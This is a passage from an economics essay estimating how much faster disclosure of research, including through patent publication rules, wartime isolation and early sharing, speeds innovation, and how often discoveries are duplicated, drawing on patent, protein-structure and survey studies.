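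Their own equations give a somewhat larger effect than that phrase suggests. With the values they chose to match the United States, the modeled economy grows at 4.2 percent a year. If ideas spread instantly, it grows at 4.8 percent, or 1.14 times as fast. Part of that increase comes from people moving into research because it has become more productive. If ideas spread instantly but the number of researchers stays fixed, the economy grows at about 4.6 percent, or 1.10 times as fast.

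The simple formula gives only 1.06 for the same growth rate and average lag. The results differ because ideas in Caballero and Jaffe's model become less useful over time. The newest ideas are the most useful, so inventors lose more by not knowing them.

Their measure can understate or overstate the lag. It starts when the patent office grants the earlier patent, so it leaves out the time between the invention and the grant, when other inventors could not read the patent. It ends when the office grants the later patent, so it includes the time the second inventor spent on the work and the application. A survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which they cite, found that rivals knew and understood 70 percent of product innovations within twelve months, and that only 17 percent took longer than eighteen months.

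The citations also suggest why a lag of a year or two has such a modest effect. They go back about sixteen years on average, with a median of about ten, so inventors mostly use knowledge that has long been public. But because inventors can't cite results they never saw, the citations don't show how much a rival's latest result would have helped.

### Whether the acceleration lasts

In both of these growth models, removing the lag raises the growth rate permanently, because both rest on the assumption that a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) give strong evidence against this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other industries,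 products and firms, with research effort rising and the productivity of each researcher falling.

*Semi-endogenous* growth models include this effect. The growth rate of knowledge in these models is:

*g* = *δS*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the stock of knowledge and *S* is research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power *λ*, the stepping-on-toes exponent. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1, each time knowledge doubles, the field needs eight times the effort to keep knowledge growing at the same percentage rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring these quantities, places the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model at *β* = 0, where ideas get no harder to find.

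Growth can stay steady only if research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If effort grows at a rate *n*, this requires *λn* = *βg*, so the long-run growth rate *g* is *λn*/*β*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4 for the whole economy, with research effort growing at 4 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 1.25 percent a year. Neither *δ* nor the lag appears in the formula, so speeding up communication does not change the long-run rate.

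Removing the lag still brings knowledge forward once. Let *s'* be the strength of *spillovers*, meaning how much a researcher's output rises with the knowledge available from others. If *s'* is 1, doubling that knowledge doubles output, before counting the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. In a field whose knowledge grows at rate *g*, a lag of *τ* years multiplies output by e^(−*s'gτ*), much as in the simpler model. When the lag disappears, output rises, and the field moves ahead until the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain. Its stock of knowledge is then larger than it would have been with the lag, by a factor of e^(*s'gτ*/*β*). That much growth takes *s'τ*/*β* years at rate *g*, so the field ends up that many years ahead.

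With *s'* = 1, a *β* of 2.4 and a lag of one year, the field ends up five months ahead of where it would have been. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes from Bloom and his co-authors a ratio of *λ* to *β* of about 0.32 for American productivity. If *λ* is 1, *β* is then about 3, and the field ends up about four months ahead. These figures depend on an assumed *s'* and on values of *β* estimated from economic productivity. A single scientific field could have a very different *β*.

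In both kinds of model, growth rises from 5 percent a year to about 5.3 percent on the day the lag disappears. In the semi-endogenous model, it then falls back towards 5 percent as new ideas become harder to find. With a *β* of 3, half of the extra growth is gone after about four and a half years. The following table shows how far ahead a field would be after losing a one-year lag, assuming 5 percent growth and an *s'* of 1.

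| Years since the lag disappeared | Months ahead if the acceleration lasts | Months ahead if it fades (*β* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 31 | 4 |

The choice of model makes hardly any difference over a few years but a large difference over fifty. Even then, the larger figure is a gain of only two and a half years of progress.

A temporary acceleration can also last a long time. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews semi-endogenous models, in which long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of changes that cannot continue forever, such as rising education and a growing share of people in research. Slow fields also adjust slowly. At 1.25 percent growth and a *β* of 2.4, half of the extra growth would remain after 23 years,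 though the extra growth would be tiny throughout.

The semi-endogenous result assumes that research effort grows at a rate that doesn't depend on what researchers discover. Links between technologies complicate this somewhat. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) finds that a technology's long-run growth depends partly on how fast related technologies grow. If a field's discoveries directly produce more researchers, the assumption fails. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this case for AI software, using a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Growth in that model accelerates until the equations reach infinity at a finite date, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents this.

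### What publishing reform might be worth

Even a small speed-up could be valuable, because the world spends so much on research. *The $1 Trillion Paradox*, a paper by Sophie Gulliver and Tom Drake (2024) for the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), estimates the value of better publishing by multiplying four numbers: annual research spending, the value produced per dollar spent, the proportional improvement from reform, and the number of years the improvement lasts.

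Gulliver and Drake start with $1 trillion of public research spending a year, growing at 6.2 percent annually, and assume that each dollar produces $3 to $8 of value. If reform made research 1 percent more valuable, the gain would be $400 billion to about $1 trillion over ten years. If it made research 15 percent more valuable for fifty years, the gain would be $139 trillion to $372 trillion. They compare these gains with a cost of $1 billion to $5 billion and get a return of 1,800 to 372,000 times the investment.

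The result depends mostly on the assumed improvement of 1 to 15 percent, which the paper lists as unknown and explores through scenarios. It mentions a study in which free online access to journals was associated with 30 percent greater scientific output. Free access affects who can read an article once it is published, and most of the paper's proposed reforms would likewise remove subscription charges and author fees. A researcher without a subscription may never read an article, however quickly it appears. The estimate therefore can't show how much science loses to publication lag.

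The lower return of 1,800 times is also less cautious than it looks, because it requires fifty years of benefits, while Gulliver and Drake's table gives ten years as the conservative period. Over ten years, with a 1 percent improvement and a cost of $5 billion, the return is about 80 times. The totals also count a dollar of benefit in fifty years as equal to a dollar today. A return of 80 times would still be excellent if reform made research 1 percent more valuable.

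In the semi-endogenous model with a *β* of 3, removing a one-year lag alone would eventually produce a one-time gain of about a third of a year's research output. On CGD's figures, a year of research is worth $3 trillion to $8 trillion, so the gain would be about $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion. If preprints have already reduced the average effective lag to three months, the remaining gain is a quarter of that. This crude calculation treats all research as equally valuable and assumes that spillovers are as strong as *s'* = 1 implies.

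*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that an invention takes about 48 years to improve the average person's health and about 60 years to raise their income. Removing a year of publication lag would bring those benefits forward by at most about a year, unless the earlier result also sped up later research.

CGD separately estimates the savings from two other parts of communication overhead. Saving each of eight million researchers 45 minutes a week in finding and opening papers would be worth $7.7 billion a year. Reducing duplicated research by 5 percent would save $25 billion a year, assuming half of all research spending goes on duplication. That share is based on an estimate that up to 85 percent of medical research is wasted, and that half of this waste comes from ignoring earlier studies. Half of 85 percent is 42.5 percent, which would reduce the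 saving to about $21 billion. Applying the medical figure to all research adds much more uncertainty than this rounding does, and the 5 percent reduction is also an assumption.

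## What happened when disclosure became faster or slower

In the growth models, removing a lag of about a year makes research 5 to 10 percent faster at first. Laws and wars have sometimes changed how soon researchers could read each other's work, so we can compare those figures with what happened. One change that economists have studied especially closely is an American law that made inventors disclose their work earlier.

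### Publishing patents after 18 months

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention. Before late 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, and it never published applications that failed. The American Inventors Protection Act changed this for applications filed from November 29, 2000. The office publishes these 18 months after filing, even if it has not yet decided whether to grant the patent. If the office took 42 months to decide on every application, one filed in October 2000 would have stayed secret until April 2004, while one filed that December would have become public in June 2002.

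Congress wanted to reduce duplication. It argued that American researchers wasted money repeating their foreign competitors' research because they could not find out about it until a patent came out. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors. As a compromise, inventors who seek no patent abroad can keep their applications secret until grant. Only 8.6 percent of successful applicants opted out of early publication in the first three years.

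In the 2022 working paper *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years on average. Their 2023 journal version puts it at about 1.5 years. The average depends on which patents are included. Patents in the working paper's sample had taken an average of 31 months to grant, which would make the change little more than a year.

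Hegde and his co-authors compared American and European patent applications for the same inventions. A simple comparison of patents before and after the law would be misleading, because the dot-com boom collapsed in the same period. Since it opened in 1977, the European office has published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the American application in each pair. An invention's importance or a slump in its industry should affect citations to both applications. The law's effect is therefore the change in citations to the American applications minus the change in citations to the European ones.

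The sample contains 316,563 American patents filed from 1998 to 2003, each with at least one European twin. Hegde and colleagues found that, after the law, the American twins received 14.7 percent more citations from other inventors in the ten years after disclosure. The increase was 5.7 percent over five years, and there was a small decrease over three years. Short periods favour the older patents because, under the old rules, the count began on the day of the grant, when a patent gets a burst of attention.

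Several checks suggest that early publication caused the increase. Citations to the European twins did not fall, so inventors weren't simply citing the American version instead. Companies cited their own earlier patents about as often as before, as expected, since they already knew about their own work. Citations did not rise for patents granted within 18 months, which would have been public by then anyway. The increase was larger in fields where patents had previously taken longest to be granted.

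### How much sooner inventors used the work

The American twins also received their first few citations 25 to 29 percent sooner, counting from the date of application. Some of this drop comes directly from the law making publication earlier, since the delay would have fallen even if everyone had waited for the patent office to publish and then reacted exactly as before.

The law brought disclosure forward by 1.5 years, but inventors' reuse came forward by much less. The first citing application used to arrive about 30 to 33 months after the original application, so a cut of 25 to 29 percent is about eight to ten months. In the raw monthly averages, without the European comparison, the wait fell by only three or four months.

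One reason is that many inventors had other ways to find out. At 30 months, many of the older applications were still secret in the United States, yet other inventors were already filing applications that would cite them. Some had probably read the European version. Others may not have known about the earlier invention until a lawyer or examiner added the citation.

The comparison with European twins also understates the effect of early publication on an invention that nobody could read about before. Every invention in the sample was already public in Europe after 18 months, usually in English, so the American publication mostly made it easier to find. When Hegde and his co-authors used Japanese twins, whose published text was in Japanese, the time to first citation fell by 37 percent, compared with 20 percent for European twins under the same method. The law had very little effect on citations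 for inventions filed through an international system that already sent its publications to both offices.

In *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (2020), Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents filed just before and just after the law took effect. They also found more citations, but these came from the same places as before and, if anything, from a slightly narrower range of technologies. They concluded that faster disclosure mainly helps people already following a subject. Citations rose particularly strongly in patents filed by firms of patent attorneys, who search earlier patents as part of their job, so some of the increase may reflect better legal searches rather than better-informed research.

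### More patents, but smaller ones

The working paper also reports that American patent applications rose by 11.9 percent relative to European ones after the law, and that the number that eventually led to a patent rose by 7.9 percent. Elsewhere, the paper puts the overall increase in patenting at 6.2 percent.

The patents themselves made narrower claims and drew on fewer areas of technology, and fewer owners paid the fee to renew them after three and a half years. Hegde and his co-authors had predicted this. In their model, inventors who know more about recent work find it worthwhile to patent smaller improvements. The number of patents therefore overstates the increase in knowledge. However, these results on quality compare patents over time without using the European twins, so the dot-com collapse may account for some of the change.

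Companies also spent more on research. The law helped firms most in fields where patents took longest to be granted, because they could see their competitors' applications much sooner. Where the speedup was 16 months greater, publicly listed firms raised their research spending by about 4 percent, a figure Hegde and colleagues report in both the working paper and the journal version. In the working paper, they compare the effect to raising the American tax credit for research by 6 to 16 percentage points.

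An increase in spending is good evidence that firms found research more worthwhile. That was far from certain, because competitors who can read about an invention earlier can also copy it earlier, as the Nobel laureates feared. But the speed-up is defined with money held fixed, so discoveries that come from extra spending don't count towards it.

The extra activity may also have been temporary. A 2003 simulation by Johnson and Popp, described in the working paper, used data from before the law and predicted a small short-run gain but no long-run gain. That agrees with the semi-endogenous models, in which faster communication brings knowledge forward once. The twins can't show whether the extra activity lasted, because the sample ends with patents filed in 2003.

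### Fewer blocked claims

If early publication reduces duplication, later inventors should try less often to patent something that already exists. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested this with patent examiners' records. A patent application lists claims, each stating something the inventor wants to protect. If an earlier patent covers a claim or makes it obvious, the examiner objects and names the earlier patent. Lück and her colleagues counted how often each patent blocked later applications in this way.

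The study compared patents from before and after the law in three ways. The first compares inventions filed only in the United States in the month before the law took effect with those filed in the month after. The second uses European patents on the same inventions. The third tests whether the change was larger for inventions filed only in the United States than for those an overseas office would have published anyway.

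| Comparison | Fall in American objections | Fall in European objections |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a month before or after the law | 9.9 to 13.3% | 5.4 to 10.2% |
| American patents and their European twins | not available | 7.2 to 7.3% |
| Filed only in the US, against filed abroad too | 3.7 to 4.5% | 2.9 to 4.0% |

The paper reports an overall range of 2.9 to 14.3 percent. The top figure seems to be an unconverted logarithm, since applying the paper's own formula to it gives 13.3 percent.

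Part of the fall could have occurred because, after the law, examiners could cite the early publication of an invention instead of the patent that followed. The study counts only objections that name the patent, so such a switch would look like less duplication. To address this, Lück and colleagues also measured objections as a share of all European citations to a patent, and that share fell by 1.3 to 5.0 percentage points. A switch should also affect both groups in the last row of the table about equally, so those figures are the most reliable of the three. They may be too low, because the law also affected the inventions filed abroad.

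Even on the highest estimate, at least 86 percent of the overlap remained. Lück and her co-authors don't explain why, but the timing suggests some reasons. Applications still stay secret for eighteen months after filing, and inventors file only after most of the work is done. Lück's team mentions Elisha Gray, whose telephone filing reached the patent office two hours after Alexander Graham Bell's. Even instant publication of Bell's filing would have come too late to save Gray any work, as with the two encryption proofs.

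Much of the overlap also involves patents that had long been public. The American records start only in March 2008, when patents filed in late 2000 had usually been out for years, whether they were filed before or after the date. Inventors were still claiming things that these patents covered. They may not have searched, or their lawyers may have claimed as much as possible and waited to see what the examiner would allow, and earlier publication does little to change either practice.

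Blocked claims are also a poor measure of wasted work, because an examiner can reject one claim in an otherwise new application, or reject an invention as an obvious step from an earlier patent even though no other team has taken that step. The study found that fewer later applications were abandoned, so the change was not limited to inventors dropping a few claims. But research spending did not fall, and Lück and her co-authors could not tell whether inventors had moved to different projects.

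Hegde and his co-authors also measured how similar each patent was to later ones in the same narrow class of technology. After the law, the closest patents became about 2 percent less similar, while those in the middle of the range became 12 percent more similar. Inventors seem to have moved away from their nearest rivals while borrowing more from other work in their class. This is compatible with the finding that citations came from a slightly narrower range of technologies, since the patents being compared all belong to one class. However, a measure based on the patents' text did not show the closest ones moving apart, so the evidence for less duplication is weaker than the evidence for more citations.

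If the law saved only the time people spend writing and rejecting hopeless claims, the benefit was small. Lück and her co-authors suggest that it prevented about 490,000 American objections in a little over nine years, each of which would have taken at least ten hours of professional work. That is equivalent to about 300 people working full time over that period.

### When the First World War cut scientists off

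Before the First World War, Harvard's library received the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* about 26 days after publication. In 1917 the delay was about 500 days. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) calculates these delays from the stamps librarians put on each issue, and uses the war to study what happens to scientists who lose access to the newest research.

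The war divided most of the scientific world into the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the fighting ended, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1924 and 1925. The boycott formally ended in 1926. German journals were still reaching Harvard about 100 days late in the early 1920s, but by 1927 they arrived almost as fast as before the war.

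Scientists soon cited recent work from the other side much less. Iaria and colleagues analysed 35,126 papers and put the decline at 85 percent, relative to citations of work from the scientist's own country. If a paper replaces a foreign reference with a domestic one, this measure counts both the loss and the gain, so the decline can exceed 100 percent. For the most-cited 1 percent of research, it was 131 percent. Their estimates imply that the other side's share of references fell by roughly half, from about 26 percent to about 13 percent.

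Scientists went on citing the other side's research from before the war, which suggests that they didn't cite the newer work because they didn't know about it, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy. The two sides' research also became less similar, as measured by the words in the titles of their papers.

To find the effect on output, Iaria and his co-authors followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. Some had relied much more than others on the other side's best research. American biochemists had relied on Germany for many of the leading results in their subject, and 32 percent of their references to top research were to work from what became the other side, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about 33 percent fewer papers a year in leading journals, compared with the biologists. Physicists in Italy depended even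 more on the other side. The estimates imply that they published 55 percent less than scientists who relied only on top research from their own country.

The quality of research also fell. Before the war, a scientist in one of the dependent fields had about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing a paper that would lead to a Nobel Prize nomination, and the estimated drop was about as large as that chance. That estimate is based on only 234 nominees, but these scientists also introduced fewer new scientific terms and fewer terms that later appeared in patents. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists.

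War can damage research in many ways unrelated to journals. Iaria and his co-authors found similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allowed for each country's deaths. The pattern also appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. Much of the loss therefore probably came from isolation.

But isolation involved much more than late journals. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The formula for a chain of steps shows that postal delays could explain little of the loss. Suppose each step of research takes two years, and the share of steps that had to wait for German results was 26 percentage points higher for American biochemists than for biologists, which is the difference between their shares of references. The delay of 1917 would then have cut the biochemists'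 output by about 14 percent, and the delay of the early 1920s by less than 3 percent. The actual loss was 33 percent over the period from 1914 to 1930. Scientists in the dependent fields had still not caught up when the data end, three years after the journals were back on time.

Scientists who miss a few years of a fast-moving subject may find it hard to return to it. They may also have lost the letters, visits and conversations that explain the practical details of experiments that articles often leave out. A faster journal can't replace those, and an AI system could do so only if somebody had written the knowledge down.

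### Cheaper access and early sharing

Other changes have made existing knowledge easier to reach without changing its publication date. Hegde and his co-authors describe work by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, who found that when the United States opened patent libraries in the 1980s, people living nearby filed more patents. The patents in the libraries had long been public, but reading them had been inconvenient. The study measured output, but some of the increase could have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere and were attracted by a new library.

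Furman and Stern studied centres that store and distribute biological materials, such as cell samples. They found that putting a material in such a centre greatly increased its later use, according to Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. A paper describing a cell line is of limited help to a team that can't get the cells. Furman and Stern measured reuse, so their finding leaves open whether the teams would otherwise have done equally good work with different materials.

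Boudreau and Lakhani also ran an experiment on sharing unfinished work, which is close to the strong version of what AI might do. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for a genetics problem from Harvard Medical School. They matched participants by skill, then randomly assigned them to three groups of about 244. The first group could see and reuse every solution as soon as a member submitted it. The second could not see each other's solutions until the contest ended. The third began sharing in the second week.

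Immediate sharing produced better solutions with less work. Scores in the group that shared immediately rose steadily and clustered near the maximum, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of trials in innovation policy. In the group that kept its work secret, more people took part, worked harder and tried a wider variety of approaches, but they spent much of that effort on approaches that performed less well.

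Early sharing therefore reduced duplication partly by reducing exploration. Once people could see a good solution, they improved it instead of looking for another. This is efficient if the solution is the right kind, but if every team starts from a poor one, the whole field could reach a dead end. The lab advises sharing early when an effective solution is already known, and waiting until work is finished when none is known.

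The contest measured quality directly, which the patent studies could not do, but it provides less evidence about speed. Everyone had the same two weeks, so the results don't show how much sooner the sharing group would have reached a given score. Everyone worked on the same problem, unlike most teams in a scientific field. And because each rule had only one group, a few unusually good programmers could have affected the result. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that early sharing would work better elsewhere. They put more weight on the trade-off between reusing other people's work and having a reason to do one's own.

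### What speed-up the evidence allows

The patent law allows a rough estimate of the speed-up. American patenting rose by 6.2 to 11.9 percent, but some of that rise came from extra spending. If spending responded to the average change in disclosure as it did to differences between firms, disclosing 1.5 years earlier raised spending by about 4.2 percent. Removing that part leaves a speed-up by a factor of 1.02 to 1.07.

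The true figure could be lower, because the later patents were more modest. It could also be higher, because many inventors could already read the European version of an application, so the law didn't get them the information any sooner. The estimate also assumes that the listed firms in the spending study were typical, and that nothing else made American patenting grow faster than European patenting. Still, the estimate is close to the 5 to 10 percent that the growth models give for a lag of about this length.

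The estimate from the war is much larger. If losing touch with the other side's research cut output by 33 percent, restoring contact would multiply output by about 1.5. This is best treated as an upper limit for a field that depends heavily on work it can't see, because few researchers today are as isolated as American biochemists were in 1917. The 33 percent also includes the effect of losing meetings and collaborators. And because it comes from comparing scientists with each other, it would overstate the total loss if biologists filled journal pages that biochemists had left empty.

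An estimate based only on citations would put the speed-up from the patent law at about 1.15 times, which is probably too high. Lawyers and examiners add some citations, and even when the cited work was useful, the new invention might not have come later without it.

Citations can also miss some of the benefit. An engineer may learn from a patent that a method works and never cite the patent. An inventor who abandons a project after reading a rival's application for the same invention leaves no citation, because there is no second patent to contain one.

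## How often the same discovery is made twice

Faster disclosure helps researchers build on each other's work. Any further gain from using AI to connect them depends on how often teams unknowingly do the same work. Sociologists and economists have counted cases since at least 1922, and their figures range from 0.02 to 63 percent, largely because they counted different things.

### What counts as a duplicate

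Replications and open races can look like duplicated discovery but aren't. In a *replication*, a team repeats a published experiment to check it. In an open race, the teams know about each other and carry on anyway, so telling them about their rivals would change little. Physicists did this in the superconductivity race of the late 1980s, which *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) uses as an example of high-stakes competition.

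Researchers also waste work when they miss an old result and rediscover it. The two amateurs who solved Erdős problem 333 repeated a result that had been in print for 48 years, so they needed a better search rather than faster publication. The rates in this section mostly concern teams working at about the same time.

Two results may also be similar without being duplicates. Economists often publish papers in close succession on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Hill and Stein point out that these papers can use quite different methods and settings, so the first doesn't necessarily make the next redundant.

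### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They said the list "could be extended considerably", according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 cases, which he called *multiples*. The best-known examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace).

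Many people have independently noticed that the same discovery tends to be made more than once. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, names Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among them, and complains that people kept rediscovering the pattern without taking it any further.

A list of duplicated discoveries proves that duplication happens, but we can't calculate a rate from it because nobody has counted the discoveries that only one person made. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would mean a rate of 15 percent if they chose from 1,000 comparable discoveries, but 0.15 percent if they chose from 100,000. The length of a list also depends on how long its compiler searched, and historians look hardest at famous discoveries.

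### Asking scientists

To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample of projects that they did not select for being duplicates. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966 and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that 63 percent of the 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists who took part said another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers, and 16 percent said this had happened more than once.

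The survey also asked scientists how worried they were about being scooped on their current research, and 1.2 percent replied that it had already happened. If scientists are halfway through a project on average, and the risk is the same throughout, the chance of being scooped over a whole project is about twice that, or roughly 2.5 percent by Clancy's estimate.

The 63 percent figure covers many projects per person, so the rate per project could still be low. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63 percent chance of being scooped at least once. If the typical respondent had completed only 20, the rate would have to be about 5 percent. The career question may give a higher answer because it includes projects that scientists abandoned after being scooped, which would no longer count as current research.

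### Counting protein structures

Structural biology has much better records, thanks to the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein examined 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. They counted a project as scooped if another team's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public between the project's deposit and its release. Deposits stay secret until release, so neither team could have copied the other's finished structure from the archive.

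Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 percent of the total, including the winners. A team that had deposited its structure had a 2.9 percent chance of being scooped. The chance was 8.1 percent in a smaller sample that focused on races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. When Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to estimate this chance for a very promising project, they guessed 27 percent on average.

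Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent is close to Clancy's estimate of 2.5 percent from Hagstrom's survey, but it covers only the time between deposit and release, usually two to six months, while Clancy's covers a whole project. If both are right, structural biologists in recent decades were scooped considerably more often than the average scientist in 1966.

Two teams that choose the same protein will probably get the same answer, because a protein has a particular shape and most teams use the same method to find it. In a field with more open-ended questions, fewer results would be exact duplicates.

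Dates also can't show whether the teams had heard of each other, so some of the 1,611 races may have been between teams that knew they were competing. On the other hand, Hill and Stein left out some of the clearest duplicates by excluding races that ended in a near tie, including pairs of papers that a journal published together.

### Comparing words and citations

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine in papers from 2007 to 2011. The field applies ideas about evolution to health and disease. According to Clancy, 3,488 new words appeared and then were used again in at least one later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6 percent, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year.

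This estimate is probably too high, because one author may have used a new word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible. Painter and colleagues looked more closely at words that stayed in use every year afterwards. They checked citations and shared authors for 22 papers that introduced such a word at the same time as another paper, and judged 19 of them to be independent.

A shared word is weak evidence of a shared discovery, however. The five lasting words were "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome", and Painter and colleagues stress that all five were already in use elsewhere in science. Two papers could both bring "triglyceride" into evolutionary medicine and report unrelated findings. The method measures how often researchers borrow the same concept at the same time, which is different from finding the same result.

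Michaël Bikard used citations to find duplicate discoveries. When researchers repeatedly cite two papers together in the same brackets, they probably think the papers make the same point. Clancy reports that Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed. The paired papers had similar text, were published close together and often appeared back to back in the same journal issue.

The pairs are useful for studying duplication but don't show how often it happens. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, which would make one pair for every 2,700. But Bikard's method could find a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and the full text was available for at least three papers that cited both. Nobody knows how many papers meet those conditions. There would be about 0.4 pairs for every 100 eligible papers if one paper in ten is eligible, and 3.7 if one in a hundred is. Hill and Stein add that the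 method misses duplicates when one paper gets nearly all the citations or the losing team never publishes.

### Two very different rates for patents

Until 2013, American patents went to whoever invented something first, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could start a proceeding called an *interference* to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period. Even if every decision involved a true duplicate, the rate of duplication would be only 0.02 percent.

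Counting ordinary patent rejections gives a much higher rate of duplication. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents issued from 1999 to 2007. Examiners cited about 14 percent of them to reject a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, as not new. Many of those applicants had claimed too much at first and still received a patent after narrowing their claims. Clancy allows for this and estimates that inventors reinvented at most about 8 percent of the patented inventions over the decade, though he puts little weight on the figure.

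The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400. Interferences were formal contests over who had invented something first, so they left out inventors who found a rival's patent before applying. Rejections include applications from people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get around it. They also include rediscoveries of inventions that had been public for years, which is one reason earlier publication of applications reduced blocked claims only modestly.

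| Evidence | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, 1966 | People already scooped on their current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% per project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Finished projects scooped before release | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | New words introduced by two or more papers in a year | 5.6% |
| American patents, 1998–2014 | Formal contests over who invented first | 0.02% |
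| American patents, 2008–2017 | Earlier patents that someone reinvented within a decade | At most about 8% |

The protein figure deserves the most weight, because the archive covers nearly every project that reached a result and allows an objective test of whether two results match. It still omits projects that ended before anyone deposited a structure.

### Projects that disappear

Scientists who drop a project because someone else has published the answer usually leave no record of it, so anyone comparing papers will miss their duplicated work.

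The protein archive avoids part of this problem. It releases every deposited structure after a year even if no paper appears, so Hill and Stein could track finished projects after they were scooped. About 85 percent still led to a paper. Scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish than the winners, so few gave up because they had lost.

Teams that are scooped earlier have more reason to stop or change direction. Among projects with the necessary dates, Hill and Stein found 979 that were scooped after deposit and 1,778 that were scooped between data collection and deposit. If all projects followed the same pattern, including those scooped before deposit would raise the scoop rate from 2.9 percent to about 8 percent. This rough figure still leaves out teams that never deposited anything.

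Teams scooped before deposit often changed their projects. They took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after deposit and were more likely to include several structures in their paper. Their titles used the word "structure" less often and words such as "function" and "mechanism" more often, so someone comparing titles could easily take the winning and losing papers for separate discoveries. Some of the losing teams also used the winner's structure to help solve their own, so their final result was no longer independent, even though their early work was a duplicate.

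Merton thought far more discoveries would be made more than once if nobody heard about the first one. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. On this view, a discovery usually has only one discoverer because other scientists learn of it through publication before they can make it themselves.

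The measured rates suggest that Merton overstated how often discoveries are duplicated. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of making a given discovery each year, the chance that nobody else will make it within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. But this result is sensitive to the projects that disappear. If the true yearly chance is 8 percent, the chance that nobody else will make the discovery in that time falls to 19 percent.

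Clancy also cites a case from the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Americans had not independently repeated that work in those 20 years.

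### Important problems attract more teams

An average rate counts minor and major results equally, though more people are likely to be pursuing the major ones. Hill and Stein found that papers on contested proteins received an average of 26.2 citations in their first five years, compared with 17.2 for uncontested ones. Of the contested projects, 14.8 percent led to a paper in the most-cited tenth for its year, compared with 8.3 percent of uncontested projects.

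These citations came after the races, so they might partly reflect the attention that a race attracts. To avoid this, Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each protein would receive, using only information that scientists had before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, according to Clancy. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group, though many of those deposits may have been deliberate follow-ups.

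Hagstrom found that more highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, even after he accounted for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patent examiners were more likely to reject later applications because of a valuable patent than because of an ordinary one.

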